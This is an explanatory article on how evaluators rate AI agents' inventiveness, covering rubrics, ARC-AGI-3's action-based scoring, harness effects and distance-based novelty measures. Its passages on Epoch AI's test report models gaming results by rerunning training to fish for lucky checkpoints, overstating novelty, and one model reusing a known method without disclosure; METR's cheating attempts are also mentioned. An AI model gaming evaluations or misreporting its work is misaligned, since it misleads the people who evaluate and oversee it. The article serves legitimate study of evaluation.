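# Scoring novel problem-solving in AI agents, and why ratings of invented approaches are hard to make objective

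## Rating how an agent solved a problem

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that repeatedly takes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Developers and outside researchers test agents by giving them problems. Most scores measure whether the agent solved the problem and perhaps how many steps it took. Some evaluators also want to rate how the agent approached the problem, particularly how inventive it was in a situation it had not met before. For this they mostly rely on a person or another AI model to read the record of the attempt and judge it using written criteria. Two careful readers can rate the same record quite differently, and there is usually no answer key to settle who is right.

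The *environment* is the game, computer system or task setting in which the agent acts. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for instance, is a set of small grid games in which the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the goal by playing. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and an interface to the environment, and it can greatly affect scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored at best 62.7% on those games in a harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together.

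A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent, including the record of what the agent did. The *approach* is the method the agent used to reach its result. A *rater* is the person or model that assigns ratings, and a *rubric* is the rater's written list of criteria, with a description of what earns each rating.

### Four runs at a locked door

Suppose an agent is in a room with a few loose crates and a locked door with a four-digit keypad. After each entry, a light shows how many digits are correct and in the right place. The agent gets no instructions. The code is 1499, and a typical person needs 30 entries to find it. The agent reaches the far side of the door in all four of its runs.

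- Run A tries the codes in order, starting from 0000, and gets in on entry 1,500.
- Run B spends six entries working out what the light means. It then starts from 0000 and changes one digit at a time, moving to the next digit whenever the count goes up. That takes another 24 entries, so 30 in all.
- Run C never finds the code. It wedges a crate against the door and slips past after 6 actions, a route the designer of the game never foresaw.
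- Run D guesses the code on its third entry. Three different guesses have a 3 in 10,000 chance of including the right one.

All four agents got through. The interesting differences are in how they did it.

### Why the method might matter

If the next door had an eight-digit code, counting through the codes, as in run A, could take 100 million entries, compared with at most 10,000 for the four-digit door. The digit-by-digit method of run B, once the agent knows what the light means, needs at most 37 entries for four digits and 73 for eight. A lucky guess, as in run D, would be 10,000 times less likely. Using the crate would work for a code of any length, but only in a room that has one. An evaluator who knows only that each agent got through the first door has no basis for any of these predictions, and predicting how an agent will handle the next problem is a large part of why people evaluate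 agents.

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, make a similar argument about brainteasers, which can often be solved by either a long search or a short insight. They define a brute-force solution as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities, and a creative solution as one driven by an insight that reframes the problem or exploits a shortcut. On 478 mathematical and logical puzzles, all seven models they tested sometimes used brute force, including on puzzles where the human solution had not needed it. The stronger models did so less. Han and colleagues argue that method matters because brute force "might generalize less well", but they did not test whether insight carries over better to new problems. Arithmetic settles that question for the locked door, but most environments are less simple.

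Better evidence supports a narrower point, that a correct answer can come from an unreliable method. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the researchers collected the solver's rule as well as the answer. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that occurred least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

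OpenAI's o3, given a text version of the grids, solved slightly more puzzles than people (75.6% against 73%). But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the one the designers intended, against about 7% for people. The comparison is a little rough, since the people saw pictures and the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the people's rules. o3 is also a 2025 model, and the percentages may be quite different for current models. Whatever the exact percentages, a correct answer can still come with a wrong or unintended rule.

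In the same experiments, Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test cases, and the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of them. A rating of an approach therefore applies only to the run that produced it, and many runs are needed to draw conclusions about the agent.

Anthropic advises developers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate, and a test that requires particular steps will fail agents that use them. Its example is a flight-booking task in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the test as written, although by Anthropic's account its solution was better for the user. This is a good argument against marking an agent down for taking an unexpected approach, but a much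 weaker one against recording that it did, because an evaluator who checks only the result cannot tell an invented solution from a lucky guess.

### What "inventive" usually means

Psychologists have the most developed account of creativity. Under their standard definition, a creative product is both new and useful. The usual reference is a 2012 paper by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who call the two requirements originality and effectiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists vary a good deal in how they express the second requirement ("useful", "effective", "appropriate to the task at hand"), and many experiments don't define creativity at all.

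The definition requires usefulness as well as novelty because novelty alone is too easy to achieve. An agent that typed its codes in the order of the digits of pi would be doing something unusual, but nobody would want to reward it unless the trick helped. Usefulness alone is also too easy to achieve, since all four runs got the agent through the door.

The definition is of limited help in rating the four runs. Run A was useful but not new. Run B was useful, and its method was perhaps new for this agent (P-creativity) but hardly new in human history (H-creativity), since anyone who has played a code-breaking game knows it. Run C was new at least to the designer. Whether it was useful depends on which of the psychologists' words one picks. Using the crate was certainly effective, but whether it was appropriate depends on whether the task was to get past the door or to find the code, and the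 agent had no instructions about which.

Some researchers would add a third criterion. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) describes the two-part definition of creativity as by far the most common, but complains that his field has paid too little attention to what it means by the word. He proposes following American patent law, which requires an invention to be non-obvious as well as new and useful. A rater who uses only the two-part definition may have no reason to prefer the crate to the digit-by-digit search. The third criterion provides one, because the light makes the search fairly obvious.

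### What a rubric looks like

Universities have used problem-solving rubrics for years, so theirs are a convenient example. The row below, condensed from Grand Valley State University's *Problem Solving Rubric* (2025), covers the solution or hypothesis that a student proposes.

| Exceeds (4) | Satisfactory (3) | Progressing (2) | Emerging (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more solutions that fit the context and take in its ethical, logical and cultural sides | One or more solutions that fit the context and take in at least one of those sides | A single "off the shelf" solution, simplistic or common, with no fitting to this problem | A solution too vague to evaluate, or one that deals with the problem only indirectly |

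Try it on the locked door, leaving aside ethics and culture. Run A looks like a 2, since trying every code is about as off the shelf as a method can be. Run B made use of the light on this particular door, so a 3 or a 4 seems fair. The crate in run C is where it gets awkward. A rater who thinks the problem was to get past the door can give it a 4, because the agent fitted its solution very closely to what was in the room. Another rater, who thinks the problem was to find the code, can give it a 1, because the crate deals with that problem only indirectly. Both have read the row correctly, and they have landed at opposite ends of it. (The lucky guess has no natural place in the row at all.)

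Grand Valley's rubric draws on the *Problem Solving VALUE Rubric* of the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), which many American campuses have adapted. AAC&U says its rubric measures the quality of a process, not an end product. It tells raters that the final product is not enough without some evidence of the student's thinking, such as a record of the student thinking aloud. For an agent, the record of a run serves roughly the same purpose. AAC&U also says it wrote the rubric for institutions to evaluate and discuss student learning, not for grading, so using it to score single runs goes beyond its intended use.

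AAC&U's *Creative Thinking VALUE Rubric*, a companion document, has a separate row for novelty. At the lowest level, the student "reformulates a collection of available ideas". At the next two levels, the student experiments with creating a novel or unique idea, then creates one, and at the highest level the student extends it into new knowledge. The row gives raters ordered levels, but they still have to decide for themselves what counts as novel.

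These are *analytic* rubrics. The rater scores each criterion separately and then adds up the scores, giving more weight to the criteria that matter more (Syracuse University, *Analytic Rubrics*). A *holistic* rubric has one overall rating and a general description of each level. The University of South Carolina's *Rubrics* guide describes holistic rubrics as faster to use but less specific in their feedback, and recommends them for creative writing, among other things. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) favors the analytic approach for AI systems that do scientific work. He argues that it may be impossible to assign a single score for how good a theoretical explanation is, and that evaluators should rate novelty separately from correctness, clarity and several other qualities.

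Separate criteria make it easier to see where two raters disagree, but they don't make each criterion clearer. The University of South Florida's *Simplified Rubric for Assessing Problem Solving* has one version with a single paragraph for each level and another that breaks the levels into separate points. The second version describes the best solutions as "insightful and elegant". One rater will think that phrase fits the digit-by-digit search perfectly, while another will think the same of the crate.

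### Which run was the most inventive?

Hardly anyone would choose run A, but sensible people can disagree about the other runs. A rater who cares most about departing from the expected will choose the crate. One who cares about reasoning will choose the digit-by-digit search, because the agent discovered how the light worked and built a method on it. Han and colleagues' definition of a creative solution covers both reframing a problem and exploiting a shortcut, so it can't be used to choose between them. A rater who sees only the number of entries will be tempted to choose the lucky guess, but one who has read the record and found no reasoning behind the guess probably won't be. Raters can even disagree about which run should come last, because run A at least had a method that was bound to work.

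Some of these disagreements are about how to weight the separate scores. Suppose two raters agree on each score for runs B and C, out of 4 (the numbers are invented).

| | Novelty | Fit to the task | Equal weights | Novelty counts double | Fit counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Run C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

With equal weights the runs tie. Doubling either weight produces a clear winner, but which run wins depends on which weight is doubled. If an evaluator fixes the weights in advance, everyone will get the same total. The more inventive run may still not get the higher total, because someone had to choose the weights.

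Other disagreements have different causes. One rater may have missed the entries in which agent B worked out what the light meant, which a second look at the record would correct. Another may never have seen anyone get past a door with a crate, while a colleague who plays a lot of video games has seen it dozens of times. Two raters who have read the whole record and know the same games may still disagree about whether going around a problem counts as solving it. Even on the simpler question of whether a rule was the intended one, Beger and colleagues found that pairs of raters agreed on average 84.8% of the time, and those raters had the designers' own rules to compare with. There is no intended answer for how inventive the crate was. Which parts of that disagreement can evaluators remove, and which will remain however well they write the rubric?

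## What result-based scores measure and what they miss

An evaluator can avoid arguments about an agent's approach by scoring only what can be counted, such as the levels the agent finished and the moves it took. Two people who count from the same record will get the same number. ARC-AGI-3, the set of grid games without instructions, has a detailed scoring system of this kind, and its designers ran into several of the problems that the locked door raises.

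### How ARC-AGI-3 turns a game into a number

The benchmark has 135 games, and the designers keep 110 of them private. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with several levels. The player has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than general knowledge.

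Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an action is any move that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls are free. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes as many actions as the human baseline gets 1, one that takes twice as many gets 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many gets 0.01. The designers explain in *ARC-AGI-3* that they square the ratio because an agent could otherwise take twice as many actions as a person and still get half marks. (The formula as printed there squares the cap too, which would make it about 1.32, but the text and the documentation both put the maximum at 1.15.)

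Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last contributes 5/15, since the first is a tutorial that an agent might pass by chance. Unfinished levels score zero, so an agent that fails only the last level can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it played the others. The total score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%.

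To set the baseline, the designers had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. The rules have changed since the launch in March 2026, when the baseline was the second-best person's count and the cap was 1.0, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

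ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for changing both in April. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could put the lowest action count out of reach, so one unlucky choice could dominate the score when the baseline was very good. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%, because nothing could make up for the weak level.

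ARC Prize puts the overall effect of the changes at about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. Suppose the second-best person had opened the locked door in 20 entries (an invented figure). Run B, with 30 entries, would have scored (20/30)², or 0.44, under the March rules. Under the April rules it scores 1 for the same behaviour, so the score depends on what people chose to put into the calculation, even though the arithmetic is objective.

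### Scoring the four runs

Here is the locked door as a single level, with a baseline of 30 actions.

| Run | Actions | Before the cap | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tries every code in order | 1,500 | (30/1,500)² = 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| B: works out the light, then searches digit by digit | 30 | (30/30)² = 1 | 1 |
| C: gets past with the crate | 6 | (30/6)² = 25 | 1.15 |
| D: guesses the code | 3 | (30/3)² = 100 | 1.15 |

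Run A would score zero on the official leaderboard because ARC Prize stops an agent once it has made five times the median number of entries a human makes. That limit, which is meant to save money, is 150 entries here.

The formula handles run A well but does less well with the other three. The crate and the lucky guess tie for first place, ahead of the only agent that learned how the lock works. The designers foresaw part of this problem. They justify the cap with an imagined level on which people need 20 actions and an AI finds an exploit that needs two. Without a cap, that level would dominate the game's score. The cap limits how much an exploit can earn, but it limits a brilliant shortcut equally. An evaluator can tell from the score only that the agent used few actions, which can result from insight, an exploit or luck.

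Another problem is that the score doesn't count thinking. The designers chose to count actions partly to penalise brute force, but this only penalises brute force inside the game. Suppose another agent knows what the light means, lists all 10,000 codes in a scratch file, and after each entry crosses out every code that doesn't fit the light's response. It would usually need far fewer entries than run B and would probably reach the cap. By Han and colleagues' definition, its method is largely brute force. Raters would likely disagree about whether it is also an inventive use of the light, and the action count can't resolve that disagreement.

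### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, the four leading models that ARC Prize tested all scored 0.5% or less. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this also required a harness adapted to the provider's models.

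These scores are very high by human standards. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. With the adapted harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human efficiency on this measure.

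The harness accounts for a surprising amount of the difference between scores. OpenAI ran its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and got 13.3% with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old history, the same model scored 38.3%.

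Astra shows an even larger gap at its "low" reasoning setting, scoring 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the adapted one. The lower score may reflect Astra losing its plan after each action more than a lack of inventiveness.

Some harnesses give a model more than memory. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on yet another. The benchmark's developers took this as evidence that a handcrafted strategy can solve some games without carrying over to others, and they exclude such harnesses from the official leaderboard.

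According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings fair if every user of the model can turn them on, but rules out harnesses that someone built for these games using knowledge of the benchmark. Anyone rating inventiveness needs a similar rule, because the clever idea in a handcrafted harness may have come from the people who built it.

### What the replays show

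ARC Prize staff also reviewed 160 game replays from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what they found. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never realised that it had to line up the container first to reproduce the target picture. In another game, GPT-5.5 wrongly suspected that it was playing the arcade game *Breakout*. An unfinished level scores zero, so an agent with half of the right idea gets the same score as one with an entirely wrong idea.

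Replays show that GPT-6 Astra, running on the standard harness, invented a shorthand for its notes. For example, the line `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code. Astra built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding a way through, then added the rules of combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize advises treating the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

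None of this earned points directly. Good notes and tools can raise the score by saving actions, but an agent that saved as many actions in a more ordinary way would score the same. It is also unclear how many points inventive notes and tools should earn. A rater might be impressed that the model invented a notation, while a programmer might reply that people often abbreviate their notes. ARC Prize described what it saw and didn't try to score it.

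### Trying to count invention itself

The research group Epoch AI has come closer to scoring invention directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip used for AI work). Their task was to develop a new post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training.

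Epoch AI compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, in which a model acts as its own teacher and learns from text that explains why an attempt failed, such as an error message. An agent's score was its technique's improvement over the starting method, as a share of SDPO's improvement. If the starting method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 53.5 would get 35% (the three scores are invented).

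Sol got 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower, and part of the gain came from improvements that Epoch AI ruled out of scope. Without those improvements, and at similar training times, Sol got 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). People had to read the transcripts to find these repeats and remove their effect from the scores.

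Owen and Bye also had to read the transcripts to find out whether anything was new. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, got the highest score in this test of invention, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It partly rebuilt SDPO without disclosing this, and searched the code it had been given for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorization. The share of SDPO's gain that a technique achieves is a reasonable measure of how well it works, but not of whether it is new.

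Deciding what to count can change a score far more than it did here. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a person. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Sol was about 11 hours when it counted attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard either number as a robust measurement. An evaluator who counts the doors an agent opens has to make the same kind of decision about the crate.

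### Games that expect a particular idea

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) is designed to test creativity with 36 text-based escape-room games in which players have to find unusual uses for objects. The main scores are the number of actions an agent takes and the number of hints it needs. The agent gets a hint whenever it goes 50 actions without progress. The best of the 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 9.0 hints and 690 actions per game, compared with 4.3 hints and 258 actions for people.

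The difficulty is that each object in the games responds only to particular tools or inputs, which the researchers' annotators took from the official guides. In one game, GPT-4o suggested using a bar of soap to make a surface slippery, to clean something and reveal a clue, or to blow bubbles to test for a current of air. The game's solution was to use it on the rusty zip of a handbag. GPT-4o's ideas are not obviously worse, but judging from Qian and colleagues' description of the software, they would have had no effect unless a guide included them.

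If the locked door were in a game like this, entering 1499 would open it, so the lucky guess in run D would succeed. Using the crate as in run C would do nothing unless someone had written that solution into the game, and an agent that kept trying it would eventually get a hint about the intended answer. EscapeBench can measure how well an agent finds other people's creative ideas, which is worth knowing, but an agent can't score points for an idea the game's designers didn't have. ARC-AGI-3 is more open to unplanned solutions, because a level ends when the player reaches the winning state and the score doesn't depend on the route.

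### How far results alone can go

There is still a good case for scoring only results. The scores are repeatable and allow direct comparisons between models and with people. An agent can't raise its score by overstating what it did. In Epoch AI's test, both models described their techniques as more novel than they were, which would have misled a rater who trusted the write-ups.

If inventiveness makes an agent better at unfamiliar problems, that should show up in its results, provided the test has enough problems the agent hasn't seen before. The ARC-AGI-3 team checked its games for overlap and considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A few memorised tricks should therefore work on only some of the games.

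They also guarded against luck by requiring that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though some tutorial levels are easier. The locked door would fail that test, because 150 different random guesses would include the code 1.5% of the time. But repeating the task would soon distinguish guessing from a working method. Across 100 doors with different codes, an agent that made three random guesses at each would open an average of 0.03 doors, while the method in run B would open them all. That may well be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which agent copes better with new problems.

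Averaging over many rooms removes luck, but it won't expose the crate trick. If every room has crates and the same faulty physics, the trick will work on all 100 doors and score 1.15 each time, and it will look like skill until someone reads the record. An average also can't show whether a particular run was inventive, which is what a rater with a rubric is trying to decide. Once models score 99.9% or 100%, their totals barely differ, however different their methods are.

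These scores also depend on a result that can be checked. A game has a winning state, and Epoch AI had a human method to compare with. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that tests of AI research have mostly covered narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much real research. ARC Prize acknowledges a similar limit in its games, which have fixed rules and goals, and says it is now exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation".

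## Novel compared with what

Calling an approach novel means comparing it with other approaches, whether or not the rubric names them. The use of the crate in run C was new to the game's designer, but a tester who had watched another agent do the same thing a week earlier would see a repeat. The two don't really disagree, because they are making different comparisons. A novelty rating has no definite value until someone specifies the *reference set*, which is the known solutions that raters compare the approach with. Someone must also specify how much detail to use when describing each approach, since two runs can differ in every keystroke and still use the same method.

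### New to the agent or new to everyone

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses two terms from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *P-creativity* (P for psychological) is novelty relative to what the agent itself has done or known before. *H-creativity* (H for historical) is novelty relative to everything that people have recorded. An idea that is new to everyone is also new to the agent, so every H-creative idea should be P-creative too, but many P-creative ideas are already on record.

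The digit-by-digit search in run B is one of those, if the agent came up with it unaided. If the agent remembered the first door, using the same search at a second would not even be P-creative. But many agents start each run with no memory of the last one, so they could work out the same method anew at each of a hundred doors. The evaluator has to decide whether to count that as one invention or a hundred. Bhushan and colleagues avoid the question by comparing each attempt only with earlier attempts in the same run.

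H-creativity is harder to check, because nobody can search everything that people have ever done. Evaluators use a stand-in for that record, which can be badly incomplete. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines counting a theorem as new whenever it is missing from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Many published theorems are not in Mathlib, so old results pass as new. So do trivial statements that nobody bothered to add and that standard software can prove automatically.

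Some reference sets are very small. In *CLAWS*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave models contest math problems with sample solutions and asked for a different solution. They counted a correct answer as creative if at least one of two judge models found it distinct from the samples. Prompts in their test sets contained at most two samples, so a standard textbook method could count as creative if it wasn't one of them.

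### What the model had already read

A language model's training data may include much of what people have published on a subject, so it is hard to tell what the agent already knew. If the training data included a guide to code-breaking games, the agent may have recalled its approach in run B. A third comparison is therefore with the training data, and this is often what people mean when they ask whether a model really invented something.

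Outsiders usually can't make that comparison, because they can't search the training data. One problem Epoch AI lists with AI results in mathematics is that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature, and hence in the training data. In Epoch AI's own test of invention, GPT-6 Astra searched the code for "SDPO", which was part of the evidence that it was drawing on an existing method. A model that recalled the method without searching for it would have left less evidence.

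Using unpublished problems helps, but a model may still solve them with a published method. In a project called First Proof, eleven mathematicians contributed research problems that they had not published, so that the answers could not be in a model's training data. *Beyond Correctness* reports that human judges of the second batch found that the models did better when a problem resembled a published result. The judges also found several cases where the models translated an existing proof line by line, keeping even its notation, without citing it. An evaluator who builds a new locked door has the same difficulty, since the model's training data may describe many other locks.

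### Problems that need more than the agent knows

P-creativity would be easier to judge with a complete list of what the agent knew at the start. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018) base a definition on such a list in *MacGyver Problems*, named after a television hero who improvises his way out of trouble with whatever is lying around.

The definition of a MacGyver problem distinguishes an agent's *world*, everything that an agent of its kind could perceive and do, from its current *domain*, the part of that world it is aware of. The problem consists of a world, a starting state and a goal that the agent could reach in its world but not through any sequence of actions in its current domain. To solve it, the agent has to extend its domain, perhaps by noticing a new property of an object or discovering a new action.

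Sarathy and Scheutz describe a hypothetical robot with a gripper, a block and a cup. The robot knows one action, picking something up and placing it elsewhere, which is enough to move the block across the table. When it must move the block without touching it, it breaks that action into smaller ones, such as grasping, lifting and moving across, and finds that it can push the cup along without lifting it. Later it turns the cup over on top of the block, notices that the block has disappeared, and forms the concept of one object enclosing another. It can then slide the cup across the table with the block inside.

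A robot that already knew about enclosing things would face an ordinary planning task here. Sarathy and Scheutz say that a task may be a MacGyver problem for one agent and not for another. The locked door isn't a MacGyver problem for any agent that can press keys, because trying every code will eventually open it. If the designer removed the keypad and left the crates, the door would become one for an agent that didn't yet know it could get past by wedging a crate.

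The definition makes P-creativity unusually concrete. An evaluator could count how many times the agent had to extend its domain, one of the measures Sarathy and Scheutz suggest. But the evaluator needs a list of what the agent knew, which nobody can write for a language model, though it is easy to write for a robot with one action. Sarathy and Scheutz also show that, even with the list, deciding whether a problem is a MacGyver problem can take an impractical amount of computation.

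### Novelty as a distance

A more practical approach is to collect some known solutions and measure how far a new one is from them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, did this for 18 engineering and scientific tasks. Their formula for the novelty of a solution *s* is

N(s) = C(s) × the smallest D(s, h) over all known solutions h

D is the distance between two solutions. C is 1 if the solution is feasible, meaning that it runs and obeys the rules of the task, and 0 if it isn't. If there are no known solutions, any feasible one has infinite novelty.

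Suppose evaluators know of two solutions to a task, and an agent's new solution is 0.6 from the first and 0.7 from the second. Its novelty, measured as the distance to the nearest known solution, is 0.6. If someone then finds a forgotten paper with a solution only 0.1 away, the novelty drops to 0.1, even though the agent's solution hasn't changed. Adding to the reference set can lower a score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so any score computed this way is an upper limit on the solution's novelty compared with all existing work.

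Zhang and colleagues intend some of this. Once an innovative solution joins the known set, similar solutions score lower. More oddly, if nobody had ever opened the locked door, the known set would be empty and run A would receive infinite novelty for trying every code in order, while an agent that did the same thing the next day would receive zero. Zhang and colleagues leave problems with no known solution out of their benchmark, partly because they can't evaluate them reliably. For the 18 tasks they kept, the known sets contain between one and seven solutions. They acknowledge that limited coverage of known solutions may bias the scores.

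The formula is exact, but a model judges the distances that go into it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads each solution and writes a summary and an outline of its method. GPT-5 then compares the descriptions of two solutions on six aspects, including how each solution frames the problem and what method it uses, and rates each difference from 0 to 4. The distance is the average of the six ratings, rescaled to a scale of 0 to 100. If GPT-5 misjudges a distance, the error carries into the novelty score.

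A solution could score high on novelty and still fail. The most novel solution in Zhang and colleagues' main results scored 83.33 out of 100 for novelty on a task about classifying images of cells. It classified almost none of them correctly, finishing 99.67 points below the best known score of 99.76. It still counted as feasible because it ran and followed the format. Zhang and colleagues treat a result like this as failed exploration and say that novelty matters only when performance comes with it.

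### Keystrokes, method or idea

Even with a complete reference set, whether an approach counts as novel depends on how detailed its description is, so Run B can be rated new or old by the same historical standard.

| Level | Description of run B | Has anyone done it before? |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | The exact list of 30 codes, in order | Almost certainly not |
| Method | Change one digit at a time and move on when the count goes up | Yes, in code-breaking games |
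| Idea | Use feedback to solve a problem one part at a time | Yes, constantly |

The method fixes the last 24 entries for this door, but the six experiments with the light could have gone about 10²⁴ ways. The full list is therefore probably unique, though nobody would call it inventive for that reason. At the other extreme, a description as broad as "got past the door" fits all four runs, so none of them counts as new. Raters generally want a description between these extremes, but there are many levels of detail to choose from, and if the rubric specifies only "a novel approach", each rater has to pick one.

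Zhang and colleagues tested whether their judge model ignored superficial differences. They took 50 programs, each with two variants that did the same job. One variant had only cosmetic changes, such as renamed variables, and the other used a different algorithm or implementation. On a 100-point scale, the judge's average distance from the original was 1.00 for the cosmetic variants and 9.75 for the others. Three graduate students rated eight of the sets, and their averages were 0 and 16.66. The judge's averages for those eight sets were 1.04 and 15.63.

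The judge evidently disregarded the renaming. But 9.75 out of 100 seems very low for a different algorithm, probably because the distance averages six aspects and a new algorithm for a small programming problem changes only one or two of them. A solution with the maximum difference in method and no difference in the other five aspects has a distance of (4/4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 × 100, or 16.7. Run B and run A could easily be that far apart, since both set out to find the code with the same keypad.

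In another test, on published AI research, the judge rated methods from the *same* school of thought as 48 apart on average, about five times the distance between the different algorithms. Methods from different schools were 65 apart. The test had only three sets of methods, so the exact numbers mean little, but an evaluator could not sensibly use the same cut-off for "novel" on both kinds of material.

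Mathematicians face a similar problem. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which reports AI-generated proofs in Banach space theory, warns that an apparently new result may already exist in different terminology or follow from a more general theorem. A search for the specific statement would miss it in either case. Whether a result that follows from a more general theorem counts as new again depends on the level of description.

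### Whether Boden's three types form a scale

Boden also sorted new ideas by how they arise, and *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) lists three ways. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in a new way. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities in an existing *conceptual space*, the range of ideas that a set of rules allows. *Transformational* creativity changes the space so that "previously impossible ideas" become possible.

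Run B is exploratory, since the agent searched the space of four-digit codes in a clever order. Run C looks transformational, because the agent stopped treating the room as a problem about codes. If the keypad were high on the wall and the agent had already learned to type codes and to stack crates, climbing on the crates to reach the keypad would be a combination of the two skills.

These types describe how an idea arose, but a rubric must rank ideas by merit. Bhushan and colleagues turned the types into such a ranking for agents that build machine-learning systems. Their raters compare each attempt with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run.

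| Rating | Name | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine | Repeating an earlier approach, or adjusting it slightly | Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0009 |
| 1 | Combinational | A new mix of parts the agent has already used | Joining features from one earlier attempt to a model from another |
| 2 | Exploratory | Something new within the same framework | Moving to a larger network of the same family |
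| 3 | Hybrid | Recombining old parts and adding a new one in the same step | Keeping the earlier model and features but averaging several copies for the first time |
| 4 | Transformational | Changing the representation, the objective or the task | Replacing one kind of neural network with a fundamentally different kind |

The instructions to the judge model are much longer than this and settle dozens of borderline cases. For instance, the judge must ignore formatting and random seeds, and give credit the first time an agent uses a new kind of setting. In effect, the rules specify the level of description, which is probably a large part of why raters can apply them consistently.

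The order is a reasonable measure of how big a step the agent took within a run, but as a ranking of merit it places some good combinations too low. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture, about evenly spaced points on a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. It is natural to call this a combination of existing tools with an existing problem, so it would get a 1, below the 2 given for moving to a larger network of the same family.

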